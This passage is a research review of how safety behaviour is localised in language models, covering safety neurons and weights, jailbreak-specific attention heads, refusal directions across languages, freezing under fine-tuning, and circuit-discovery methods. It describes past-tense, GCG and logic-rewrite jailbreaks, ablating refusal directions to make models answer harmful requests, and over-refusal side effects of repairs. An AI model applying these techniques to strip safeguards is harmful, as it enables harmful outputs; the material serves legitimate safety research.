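The drop in overlap after removing utility components gives a lower bound on how many of the shared components were general-purpose. For SafeNeuron on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the overlap fell from 0.62 to 0.16. Before the removal, 62 of every 100 neurons that appeared in any of the ten safety sets appeared in all of them. If the removal took neurons only from those 62, it had to take about 55 to reach 0.16, leaving 7 shared neurons out of 45. If it also took some of the other 38, it had to take even more of the 62. So at least 88% of the neurons common to all ten sets were also utility neurons. The same calculation gives at least 82% for each of the other three models.

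For single weights on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with cut-offs of 1% for both safety and utility, at least about 66% of the agreement between Wanda's sets comes from general-purpose weights, compared with at least about 39% for SNIP's. SNIP's sets agreed least to begin with, but less of their agreement is known to come from general-purpose weights.

Li and colleagues then kept the safety cut-off at 1% but excluded the top 9% of weights for utility instead of the top 1%. The overlap between the harmful datasets fell only from 0.20 to 0.17 with SNIP and from 0.31 to 0.27 with Wanda. Some weights therefore ranked in the top 1% for all ten harmful datasets but outside the top 9% for ordinary instructions.

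These weights are the study's best candidates for a common safety mechanism, but they may have the simpler role of helping the model produce phrases such as "I cannot". For SNIP and Wanda, every harmful request was paired with a refusal, and refusals are much alike whatever the request. Comparing these weights with those that score highly on refusals of harmless requests would help settle this.

A component that serves utility can still be essential to safety. Chen and colleagues found neurons that matter for both safety and helpfulness. In Llama2-7b, they copied the activations of about 15,000 of these neurons from a version trained for helpfulness into one trained for safety. This raised the helpfulness score by 9.3 points, but it also raised the cost score, where higher means less safe, by 9.7. Copying in the other direction lowered the cost score by 12.9 and the helpfulness score by 3.5.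 The same trade-off appeared in Mistral and Gemma.

### How much depends on the choice of requests?

As more sets of harmful requests are added, the overlap between the components found for them can never rise, because the number of components common to every set cannot grow and the total number found cannot shrink. Some decline is therefore expected, but it should level off if a stable region exists.

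For SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, different datasets appeared to point to the same components when added in one order, but less so in the reverse order. Li and colleagues started with the original dataset, added the nine sampled datasets one at a time and removed the utility neurons. The last addition reduced the overlap by only 3.3%. When they reversed the order, adding the original dataset last reduced the overlap by 23.7%.

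Both orders end at an overlap of 0.19, so the nine sampled datasets must have had an overlap of about 0.25 before the original was added. The nine came from PKU-SafeRLHF and were almost identical in average meaning, while the original came from elsewhere and differed slightly. A researcher who had sampled only from PKU-SafeRLHF could easily have concluded that the search was settling on a stable region.

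The source of the requests clearly matters. The original dataset's overlap with each of the others was at least 0.10 lower than the overlap between any other pair. But even the nine datasets with nearly the same average meaning together had an overlap of only 0.25, so much of the disagreement must come from which 200 requests were sampled.

Li and colleagues also built datasets that each covered one type of harm. They used five types, including cybercrime, drugs and human trafficking, for SNIP and Wanda, and twelve for SafeNeuron. To measure how similar two datasets were in meaning, they converted each request into a vector with a separate model, averaged the vectors in each dataset and compared the averages. They then tested whether similar datasets led to similar components.

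| Method | Correlation between similarity of meaning and overlap | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.51–0.55 | 0.10–0.13 |
| SNIP, Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.67–0.68 | 0.03 |
| Wanda, both models | 0.74–0.77 | 0.01 |
| SafeNeuron | 0.12–0.28 | 0.02 for the result of 0.28 |

The relationship is clearest for Wanda. For SNIP on the smaller model, it is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Five datasets make only ten pairs, and each dataset appears in four of them, so the pairs are not independent and the p-values are probably too low.

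SafeNeuron's weak correlation could mean that the method picks up patterns inside the model that have little to do with the subject of the request, as Li and colleagues suggest. Random variation between samples could also be hiding the effect of the subject, which would fit the disagreement among the nine similar datasets.

### Safety layers: a consistent area with no consistent edges

The first stage of the safety-layers method, which compares how a model represents harmful and harmless questions at each layer, gave consistent results. Li and colleagues repeated it with ten sets of harmful questions on four models, and the gap between the two kinds of question opened and levelled off at closely corresponding layers each time.

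The second stage is supposed to find the exact block from its effect on over-rejection, the refusal of harmless requests. The code for counting refusals was not available, so Li and colleagues tried two replacements, a search for key phrases and a GPT-4 judge. The judge's labels closely matched a human rater's, but neither replacement reproduced the published number of refusals for Llama 2, even before any scaling.

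They then used the GPT-4 judge with the original 731 requests and two new sets of the same size. The method places the end of the block where refusals peak. Llama 2's refusals peaked at several layers on the new sets, and across all three sets the peaks fell at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29. For Llama 3, they fell at layers 13, 16 and 28. Gemma's curve on the original requests was too smooth for the method to locate an end.

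This failure does not prove that the published layers were wrong, because the original counting code is missing. The differences in results between the three sets of requests are better evidence against the method, since Li and colleagues used the same judge for all three.

### Different components, similar effects

Li and colleagues present their findings as a diagnosis of the methods' consistency, and do not claim that the methods fail where others have shown them to work. They acknowledge that they used mostly English datasets, a few models of moderate size, only four methods, and a measure based only on set membership. They leave open how overlap relates to safe behaviour, and call for research on it.

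Chen and colleagues tested behaviour directly. They found their 20,000 neurons in each model using prompts from HH-Harmless, which they also used for safety training, then ran their patching test on requests from four other datasets. The table, calculated from their scores, shows how far the patch closed the safety gap between the models before and after safety training.

| Test dataset | Llama2-7b | Mistral-7b | Gemma-7b |
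|---|---|---|---|
| Beavertails | 102% | 97% | 81% |
| RedTeam | 104% | 87% | 67% |
| HarmBench | 81% | 82% | 71% |
| JailBreakLLMs | 80% | 74% | 77% |

The same neurons closed at least two thirds of the gap every time, and the models' ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed. This is good evidence of functional transfer from one dataset to another. However, the experiment makes transfer easier because the safety-trained model supplies fresh activations for every new request. The neurons only have to carry its response to that request, rather than contain a fixed rule that works for all requests.

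Chen and colleagues also repeated the search with prompts from Beavertails and JailBreakLLMs, and the neurons they found had similar effects to those found with HH-Harmless. They did not report how many neurons the lists had in common. In another experiment they found an overlap of more than 95%, but they changed only the random seed used in training, so this figure measures stability across training runs, not across datasets.

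Strong transfer can occur with low overlap. Suppose refusal depends on 100 neurons and fails whenever 30 of them are disabled. A method identifies 50 of these neurons using one dataset and 50 using another, with 20 in both lists. The overlap is 20/80, or 0.25, yet disabling the neurons in either list would stop the model from refusing requests from either dataset. If the model has redundant routes to refusal, the same could happen with no overlap.

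High overlap does not guarantee transfer either, since two lists might share only general-purpose neurons. To relate overlap to transfer, a researcher would have to find a list of components with each of several datasets, measure how much the lists overlap, and then ablate each list and test the model on requests from all the other datasets. Li and colleagues did the first half, and Chen and colleagues did something close to the second half with a different method and different models.

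### Directions instead of components

All these searches pick out individual components, which may be the wrong unit. Safety might instead depend on a direction in weight space, meaning a particular pattern of small changes spread across many weights. That direction could be stable even if searches for single weights kept finding different parts of it.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion parameters. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and used singular value decomposition to find the main directions of the difference. The top $k$ directions formed a candidate "safety subspace".

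They then fine-tuned the aligned model on either maths problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the resulting change that lay inside the candidate subspace:

$$W_{\text{parallel}} = W_A + P_k \Delta_T$$

Here $W_A$ is the aligned model's weights, $\Delta_T$ is the change from fine-tuning, and $P_k$ keeps the part of that change along the top $k$ directions. If these directions were specific to safety, they should matter more for harmful training than for maths training.

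In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, keeping the top quarter of the directions preserved similar shares of the gain in maths accuracy (43%) and the rise in harmfulness (46%). Keeping a random quarter preserved about 20% of each. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that changes in the top directions have large effects whatever the model is learning.

In some models, the top directions' advantage over random ones differed more between maths and harmful training. In Llama-2 7B, the top quarter preserved 40% of the gain in maths and 36% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 30% and 10% for a random quarter. The advantage was much greater for harmful training, so a link with safety remains possible, although the gain in maths was small enough for rounding to affect the percentages.

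To test whether a developer could filter out harm, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned models on maths data mixed with harmful examples, then removed the part of the change that lay along the top directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did maths accuracy. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness by a similar amount and lowered accuracy less.

The candidate directions might have been the wrong ones, so they also compared the main directions of the different changes with one another. Alignment makes a model safer and harmful fine-tuning makes it less safe, so a shared safety subspace should make these two changes especially similar. They were not the most similar pair in any layer of any model, and the strongest similarity was between the maths and harmful changes.

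That result may partly reflect how the models were trained. The maths and harmful changes both came from short fine-tuning runs on the same aligned model, while the developers' alignment training was a separate and much larger process. But Ponkshe and colleagues also did their own safety tuning on the base models, and the resulting change was most similar to the change from maths. Similar training methods alone would not explain why it resembled the maths change more than the harmful one.

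Finally, they compared the models' activations on maths problems and on two sets of harmful prompts. The two harmful sets did not consistently share more of their main directions with each other than with the maths problems. A model could still represent harmful and harmless requests differently, because two groups of points can spread out in the same directions but sit in different places, as two parallel lines do. The result is compatible with Wei and colleagues' finding that a single attention head is often enough to distinguish the two kinds of request.

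Ponkshe and colleagues accept that adding or removing a single direction in a model's activations can strongly affect refusal. They distinguish this control, which applies to one version of a model and one kind of prompt, from a stable subspace that is specific to safety and survives further training. Their experiments are evidence against such a subspace, but they tested only linear subspaces, so safety might still have a separate nonlinear structure.

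## Do the findings carry over to other attacks, tasks and models?

Search procedures carry over to new attacks and models better than the components they find. Which attention heads and neurons a search finds depends on the attack, the training method and the model. A refusal direction, which is a pattern in a model's activations, transfers between most of the languages researchers have tested, as long as the model refuses reliably in the language used to find the direction.

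### Heads that matter for one attack

A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get a harmful answer from a model trained to refuse. A simple kind puts the request in the past tense, asking how people used to do something. In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) looked for the attention heads that let this jailbreak work in four models with seven to nine billion parameters each.

They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, generated 20 rewordings of each, and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers. They then separated the requests that a model refused in the present tense but answered in the past tense from those it refused in both. For each group, they built a circuit by comparing past-tense and present-tense runs, using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). This method estimates the effect of patching every edge without running a separate experiment for each:

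$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z_u - z'_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial\,(\text{input of } v)}$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of component $u$ in the two runs, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the change in the model's output. The method averages the gradient at $m$ points (100 in this study) on the straight line between the two runs, then multiplies the average by the difference in activations to estimate how much the edge matters.

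Between 7 and 11 heads per model appeared only, or mainly, in the circuits for successful attacks. Setting these heads to zero lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 1 to 2 for random heads. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ASR fell from 42% to 29%, so the heads contribute to the attack's success but don't account for most of it.

Some of these heads may have little to do with tense. In the group of successful attacks, the past-tense run included a harmful answer and the present-tense run included a refusal. In the other group, both runs included refusals. A head that helps the model comply might therefore appear only in the first group. When Park and colleagues trained simple classifiers on each head's activations to tell past from present tense, the best head in Llama reached 77% accuracy, but others did poorly.

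Park and colleagues also ran Sahara, Zhou and colleagues' search for safety heads, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the JailbreakBench requests. They shrank each head's query matrix, limited the search to one step and marked every head with a score above zero. Many of the marked heads appeared in the circuits for both successful and failed attacks. Sahara found fewer of the heads specific to past-tense jailbreaks. Park and colleagues compared the lists on a heat map without calculating the overlap.

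Park and colleagues suggest that Sahara misses these heads because it scores a whole dataset at once. But the two methods also used different information. EAP-IG compared past-tense with present-tense versions of a request, and they then compared successful with failed attacks. Sahara made neither comparison, so nothing directed it towards heads involved in tense. A fairer test would run Sahara separately on successful and failed attacks and subtract one list of heads from the other.

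Repeating the EAP-IG search on other attacks gives clearer evidence that the heads differ from attack to attack. Park and colleagues tried GCG, which adds a string of characters chosen by optimisation, and LogiBreak, which rewrites the request in formal logic. In Llama, they found 11 heads for past-tense attacks, 4 for GCG and 2 for LogiBreak. The past-tense and GCG lists share one of their 14 distinct heads, an overlap of 0.07, and the LogiBreak list shares none with either.

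ASGuard, a repair based on the past-tense heads, nevertheless helped against all three attacks. It learns scaling factors that weaken the heads, fine-tunes the model to refuse while those factors are in place, and then removes the factors. In Llama, the attack success rate fell from 42% to 8% for past-tense attacks, from 15% to 1% for GCG and from 30% to 15% for LogiBreak, although the training used only past-tense examples.

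Much of this transfer could come from the model becoming more cautious in general, because the repaired model refused 67% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, up from 29%. When Park and colleagues applied the same procedure to ten random heads, the success rate of the past-tense attack fell even further, to 5%, but refusals of harmless requests rose to 89%. So lowering the attack's success rate did not require finding the right heads, though targeting them led to fewer refusals of harmless requests.

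### Refusal in other languages

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a model's activations controls much of its refusal behaviour. To find it, a researcher averages the residual stream over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, at a chosen layer and token position, and subtracts:

$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{v}^{\text{harmful}} - \mathbf{v}^{\text{harmless}}$$

Removing the direction from an activation $\mathbf{x}$ leaves $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$, where $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is $\mathbf{r}$ scaled to length 1. The researcher does this at every layer and token to suppress refusal, and adds the direction at one layer to encourage it.

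*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a direction found in one language controls refusal in others. The researchers translated English requests into 13 languages and computed candidate directions in each language from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They rejected candidates that changed the model's output too much on other text, and chose the one whose removal reduced refusal most on a separate set. They tested the chosen direction on 572 harmful requests per language.

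Removing the English direction sharply increased harmful answers in all the languages where the models normally refused. Removing directions from German, Chinese or Thai had the same effect, raising compliance to around 90% or more in models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. This is strong evidence of functional transfer, because Wang and colleagues chose each direction without using the language they later tested. But the requests were translations of the same English set, so the experiment varied the language but not the type of harm or the style of attack.

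Yoruba was the only language in which the models often complied before any intervention. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with three more languages that have little training data. The model answered 25% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik, compared with 5% in English.

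The English and Belarusian directions transferred well. Removing the Belarusian direction raised compliance to at least 90% in all four languages. Removing the Bashkir direction left compliance in English at about 6%, while removing the Tajik direction raised it to 33%.

To allow for languages in which the model already complied with most requests, Ivanova calculated

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{post}} - c_{\text{base}}}{1 - c_{\text{base}}}$$

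where $c_{\text{base}}$ and $c_{\text{post}}$ are the compliance rates before and after removing the direction. A value of 1 means the model stopped refusing altogether, and 0 means nothing changed. For the Bashkir direction on Bashkir requests, $\Delta$ was −1.30. That is a fall in compliance from 88% to about 72%, so removing the supposed refusal direction made the model refuse more often. Such extreme values need care, because when the model already answers 92% of requests, a change of one percentage point moves $\Delta$ by about 0.12.

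Ivanova concludes that languages with very weak safety training yield directions too weak or noisy to control refusal reliably in any language. This slightly overstates the case for Tajik, whose direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%. The directions probably transfer poorly because the model rarely refuses in these languages, so the difference between harmful and harmless prompts mostly reflects their subject matter.

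Adding the English direction also protected the weaker languages less. It cut compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

### Refusing for a different reason

Models also refuse questions when they do not know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares these refusals with refusals of harmful requests, using linear classifiers trained on activations. Classifiers trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals fairly well, but those trained on knowledge refusals were less successful at recognising safety refusals. The pattern held in three model families.

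A search for safety components may also find components that serve refusal in general. Classifiers alone cannot confirm this, because a model may not use all the information in its activations.

### The same base model with different safety training

Different safety training methods can produce different refusal circuits in the same base model. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* compares three ways of training Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate good answers. Reasoning-augmented SFT adds an explanation of why each request is safe or harmful. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

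The researchers tested the nine resulting models with activation patching on 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They chose the five layers with the largest effects, then measured their MLPs and leading attention heads. In the table, components with positive scores support refusal and those with negative scores oppose it.

| Model | SFT | Reasoning-augmented SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One head dominates (−0.33) | One MLP dominates (+0.90) | Effects spread across MLPs |
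| Gemma-2-9B | Similar effects throughout (+0.24 to +0.47) | MLPs dominate (strongest −0.44) | Similar effects throughout (+0.24 to +0.47) |
| Qwen3-8B | Late MLPs support refusal | An MLP opposes refusal (−0.36) | An MLP (+0.48) outweighs the strongest head (+0.19) |

In Llama, the most influential components were attention heads under SFT and MLPs under the other training methods. In Qwen, MLPs were the most influential under every method. A circuit-finding method that searches only attention heads, like Sahara, could therefore miss most of the refusal circuit in Qwen.

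The comparison between heads and MLPs is not quite even, because an MLP's score covers the whole module, while a head's score covers only one part of the attention module. The choice of layers also favours late ones, which will tend to score highly because replacing the entire residual stream there leaves the model little chance to change its answer afterwards.

The differences could come from the amount of training data as well as the training method. SFT and its reasoning version used 20,000 prompts, while ORPO used 11,179 because it needed paired answers. The researchers also used one random seed throughout, so they could not measure how much the circuits would vary between training runs. Even two runs of the same Gemma model differed on whether to refuse 18 of the 256 harmless prompts.

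Resampling the prompts changed Gemma's ranking of components little after reasoning-augmented SFT (rank correlation 0.93), but much more after SFT (0.45) and ORPO (0.39). Low correlations are expected when many components have similar effects, because small changes in the data can reorder them. In Qwen, the correlation was between 0.79 and 0.90 for all three methods.

The models also differed in which attacks worked on them. After SFT, Llama and Gemma were especially vulnerable to role-play and similar changes of wording, while Qwen resisted these better but remained vulnerable to encoded requests. The researchers link this difference to the roles of attention heads and MLPs, but did not test the link by changing a model's circuit and checking whether its vulnerabilities changed.

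Components that were important in a patching test were not reliably good places to intervene. In the Gemma model trained with reasoning, adding the refusal direction at the layers with the largest patching effects cut the attack success rate by 5.8 percentage points, compared with 18.8 points when it was added at the layers where the direction itself was largest.

### Repeating a search on other models

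*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether methods for ranking neurons (here, rows of a weight matrix) work across models. It compared two attribution methods, integrated gradients (IG) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), with simpler rankings based on weights and activations. Attribution methods trace a model's output back through its computation. IG does this by averaging gradients, as EAP-IG does, and LRP by dividing the output score among components one layer at a time.

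They began with five base models of 1 to 12 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. If a ranking is good, deleting the rows at the bottom should do little damage. They deleted 30% of rows and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. They also checked whether 8 samples of text gave the same bottom 30% as 128 samples. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

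| Ranking method | Overlap between 8 and 128 samples | Perplexity after deleting the lowest-ranked 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.98 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.93 | 139,874 |
| IG | 0.76 | 98 |
| LRP | 0.64 | 830 |
| LRP and IG combined | 0.73 | 66 |

Wanda's rankings were the most stable, hardly changing with more data, but they were the worst guide to which rows the model could do without. Deleting the rows Wanda ranked lowest destroyed the model. High overlap between searches is therefore not enough to validate a method. However, the result does not show that Wanda fails in its original form, because Eswar and colleagues used it in an unusual way. They added up its scores for each row and ranked rows from every layer together, whereas Wei and colleagues ranked the weights within each row.

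For refusal, the researchers tested four instruction-tuned models, three from the Llama family and one Qwen. They looked for rows that promoted compliance with harmful requests more than with matched harmless ones, then deleted those rows to make the model refuse more. They used 64 pairs of requests to find the rows and 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests to test the result, in each of five areas: hate, crime, adult content, medical advice and legal advice.

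In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, deleting the rows chosen by the attribution methods raised the refusal rate for harmful requests about hate and crime to between 82% and 95%. Before the deletion, the model had refused 49% of those about hate, the highest rate for any area. Afterwards, it still refused no more than 8% of the matched harmless requests. Deleting the same number of random rows in each layer was much less effective. For crime, deleting LRP's rows led to 93% refusal, compared with 26% for random rows, so the particular rows mattered as well as the layers.

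The deletions also had side effects. Refusal of harder harmless requests rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%, and accuracy on maths problems fell by 22 to 34 percentage points after the hate and crime edits. Deleting the rows found for hate and crime also increased refusal on a separate benchmark of 45 harm categories, but this could be because the model became more cautious about everything.

The procedure worked on all four models. IG produced more refusal than LRP in 9 of 10 comparisons on the two smallest models, while the two methods were even on the larger ones. Eswar and colleagues ran a new search on each model and did not try one model's rows on another.

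Eswar and colleagues also found that the top 1% of rows chosen by LRP and IG overlapped by only 3% to 6%, against 0.5% by chance, yet deleting either set increased refusal. They conclude that refusal is redundant and that many different sets of rows can produce the same change.

The subject of the requests still affected which rows a single method chose. With LRP on Qwen3-8B, the overlap was 0.45 between hate and crime and 0.29 between medical and legal advice, but at most 0.13 between subjects from different pairs. A region found with requests about crime may therefore miss much of what matters for medical advice.

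### Moving a direction from one model to another

To transfer a refusal direction from one model to another, researchers first have to learn a map between the two models' activations, because the same position in the two models' vectors need not mean the same thing. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a linear map fitted to both models' activations on the same harmful and harmless prompts.

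A flexible map could succeed even if the models represent refusal differently, by learning where the target model's own refusal direction lies and sending the source direction there. The researchers therefore also used a map that could only rotate vectors. Removing the rotated direction raised ASR in every non-transformer model they tested, while a random direction sent through the same map had much less effect.

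This is good evidence that models with different designs share some structure related to refusal. Restricting the map to a rotation may not fully remove the problem, because a rotation fitted on harmful and harmless prompts could still line up the main difference between the two groups. Fitting the map without refusal data would be a stricter test. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) does this, and *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* (2026) also avoids using refusal examples from the target model.

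Directions have passed more demanding transfer tests than lists of weights have, especially across languages. But none of these studies compares the two on the same model and requests, so they do not establish that directions transfer better. Removing a direction from every layer and token is also a much broader change than deleting a few weights. Any advantage would apply to directions in activations, as Ponkshe and colleagues found no directions in the weights that were specific to safety.

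### Does freezing a safety region protect it?

Ablation tests whether the chosen components matter in the current model. Freezing is a harder test because those components must keep the model safe while the rest of the model changes. Shen Li and colleagues preserved safety by freezing whole layers, and Zhao and colleagues did so by freezing neurons, but Wei and colleagues found that freezing individual weights did not stop fine-tuning attacks.

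How much of the model was frozen may explain part of the disagreement. In one experiment, Shen Li and colleagues scaled layers 7 to 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which are 6 of its 32 layers, or about 19%. Wei and colleagues used subtraction to find fewer than 3% of the weights. Freezing a whole layer also protects the weights that serve both safety and ordinary tasks, which subtraction deliberately leaves out.

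The studies may also have used different standards for success. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusal by accident, whereas an attacker chooses the training to remove it. Freezing a region could prevent accidental weakening without stopping a deliberate attack, so the results may not conflict.

Freezing will probably fail against a determined attacker, because training can still change the inputs that frozen weights receive from earlier layers and can make later layers stop using their output. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeNeuron*, use this flexibility to improve safety. They freeze the neurons that respond more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones, train the rest of the model to refuse, then find and freeze the new safety neurons and repeat. Their method is unrelated to the one of the same name by Li, Su and colleagues.

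Wang, Liang and colleagues report that freezing part of a model and training the other parameters to be safer makes the model significantly more robust when an attacker disables safety neurons, because the training creates additional routes to refusal. If so, training outside the frozen region can probably also create routes that bypass the existing ones. Their experiment does not test this directly, since its training was meant to make the model safer.

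To settle the dispute, researchers would need to freeze layers, neurons and weights in separate runs on the same model, freezing the same share of parameters each time, and then fine-tune on both harmless and harmful data. They would also need runs that freeze randomly chosen parameters, because freezing any large part of a model limits what it can learn.

### Which kind of generalisation each result tests

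The table sorts these results by the kind of generalisation they test.

| Evidence | Kind of generalisation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues: separate searches for three attacks | Convergent identifiability, extended from datasets to attacks | Almost no heads in common |
| Park and colleagues: past-tense repair tested on other attacks | Functional transfer of the repair | Worked, with much more over-refusal |
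| Wang and colleagues: one direction across languages | Functional transfer | Strong where the model already refuses reliably |
| Ivanova: directions from languages with weak safety training | Functional transfer | Weak or inconsistent |
| *Beyond Shallow Alignment*: three training methods | Same components after different training | Often different components |
| Eswar and colleagues: new searches on four models | Procedure works on another model | Worked, but the better method varied |
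| Eswar and colleagues: LRP against IG | Stability when the method's settings change | Different rows, similar effects |
| *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*: direction moved between models | Functional transfer, through a learned map | Worked better than a random direction |
| Freezing studies | Functional transfer through further training | Disputed |

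## Why does a circuit change when the data or the settings change?

A circuit can change while the model stays the same because every circuit is an estimate. Researchers build it from scores that vary from prompt to prompt, and it also depends on their rule for choosing which edges to keep. Most of the evidence comes from small models and simple language tasks, where it is practical to repeat a search many times.

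### From scores to a circuit

Méloux and colleagues treat circuit discovery as a pipeline. The researcher scores each edge on each prompt, averages the scores over the identification dataset, and keeps the edges whose averages pass a threshold. The quantity she wants for an edge $e$ is

$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[S(e,x,x')\right]$$

where $S$ is the edge's score on prompt $x$ when the counterfactual input $x'$ supplies the replacement values, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the full range of prompt pairs that count as examples of the behaviour. She cannot test the full range, so she uses the average over a sample. That average depends on which prompts she drew, how she built the counterfactuals and which formula she used for $S$.

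Three tasks recur in this work:

| Task | Example prompt | Correct continuation | Counterfactual input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" | "Mary" | The second "John" becomes a third name |
| Greater-Than | "The war lasted from 1741 to 17" | Any two digits above 41 | The first year ends in 01 |
| Subject-verb agreement (SVA) | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" | "The key on the cabinet" |

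In each case, the counterfactual changes one thing and a researcher can measure success from the probabilities of a few tokens, but neither is true of refusal.

### ACDC: deleting edges one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching that researchers had previously done by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the model's output:

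1. Start with the full graph of edges and choose a threshold $\tau$.
2. Take an edge that enters the current component, and replace the values it carries with those from the counterfactual input.
3. Compare the reduced graph's predictions with the full model's, averaged over the dataset.
4. If the predictions have moved away from the full model's by less than $\tau$, delete the edge for good. Then go on to the next edge.

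The test in step 4 is

$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where $G$ is the full model, $H$ is the graph that remains so far, and $H_{\text{new}}$ is that graph without the candidate edge. On Greater-Than, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

ACDC's decision to delete or keep an edge depends on the deletions before it. If two edges can each perform the same function, ACDC deletes whichever it tests first and keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues treat the testing order as a setting and report one case in which it affected their results.

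Conmy and colleagues also found that the quality of a circuit depended heavily on the replacement values. Two of their test models were tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. ACDC did poorly on both with counterfactual values, but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros. On ordinary language models, however, they prefer counterfactual values, because zeros can push a model into states it would never normally enter. Settings that work on a model with a known circuit may therefore not suit a model whose circuit is unknown.

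The threshold also has a large effect. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on five Pythia models. Moving to the next threshold up or down in their list changed the circuit's size by a factor of about two or three. Even if the smaller circuit lay entirely inside one twice its size, their overlap would be only 0.5.

### EAP: estimating every edge at once

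Testing each edge separately is expensive. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 hours of GPU time to extract 75 circuits from models with at most 1.4 billion parameters. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

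$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v L(x)$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original prompt and on the counterfactual input. $L$ is a loss that rises as the model does worse on the task, and $\nabla_v L(x)$ is its gradient with respect to the input of $v$.

EAP uses a first-order Taylor approximation. It measures the slope of the loss at the original activation and assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to the counterfactual activation. The estimate is exact if the loss is linear between the two activations, but a neural network's loss is rarely linear over a large change.

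*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared EAP's estimates with exact patching in a small model that completes Python function documentation. The scores were only weakly related ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the fitted line suggested that EAP overstated effects about twofold. Even so, EAP recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. Rough scores can be enough to separate important edges from irrelevant ones, but they are less useful for ranking edges near the threshold. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-found circuits are an imperfect standard.

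### EAP-IG: averaging the slope

EAP fails badly when the slope at the original prompt is close to zero. Suppose the loss is 0 when an edge's activation is above 1, and rises steadily to 1 as the activation falls from 1 to 0. The original activation is 2 and the counterfactual one is 0. Patching the edge raises the loss by 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) addressed this with EAP-IG, which Park and colleagues later used on past-tense jailbreaks. EAP-IG replaces the single slope in EAP's formula with the average of the slopes at $m$ points between the two inputs. Text can't be blended directly, so the method creates these points by blending the two prompts' token embeddings, the vectors the model starts from.

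If $m = 5$ and the activation changes evenly along the path, the points in the example are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The slope is −1 at the first two points and zero at the rest, so the average is −0.4. Multiplying this by the change in activation, −2, gives a score of 0.8, which is much closer to the true effect of 1.

EAP-IG still makes a linear approximation, since it multiplies one average slope by one total change. It also adds a setting, the number of points it averages over. Hanna and colleagues found that 5 were enough, while Park and colleagues used 100.

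Researchers must then turn the scores into a connected graph. Hanna and colleagues found that a greedy search produced more faithful circuits than keeping the highest-scoring edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that keeping only the top edges can leave disconnected pieces. When they compared circuits of matched size in the larger Pythia models, EAP-IG's circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC's recovered 79% to 99%. The choice of search method alone can therefore change the circuit substantially.

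### How much do the scores vary between prompts?

An edge's effect can vary from prompt to prompt, so one prompt may not be enough to measure it. Méloux and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small by exactly patching every edge on every prompt for IOI and Greater-Than. They report that the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of an edge's scores divided by the absolute value of their mean, was often about 0.5. At that level, an edge with an average effect of 0.10 would typically be about 0.05 above or below that on a given prompt. Because the patching was exact, approximation error does not explain this variation.

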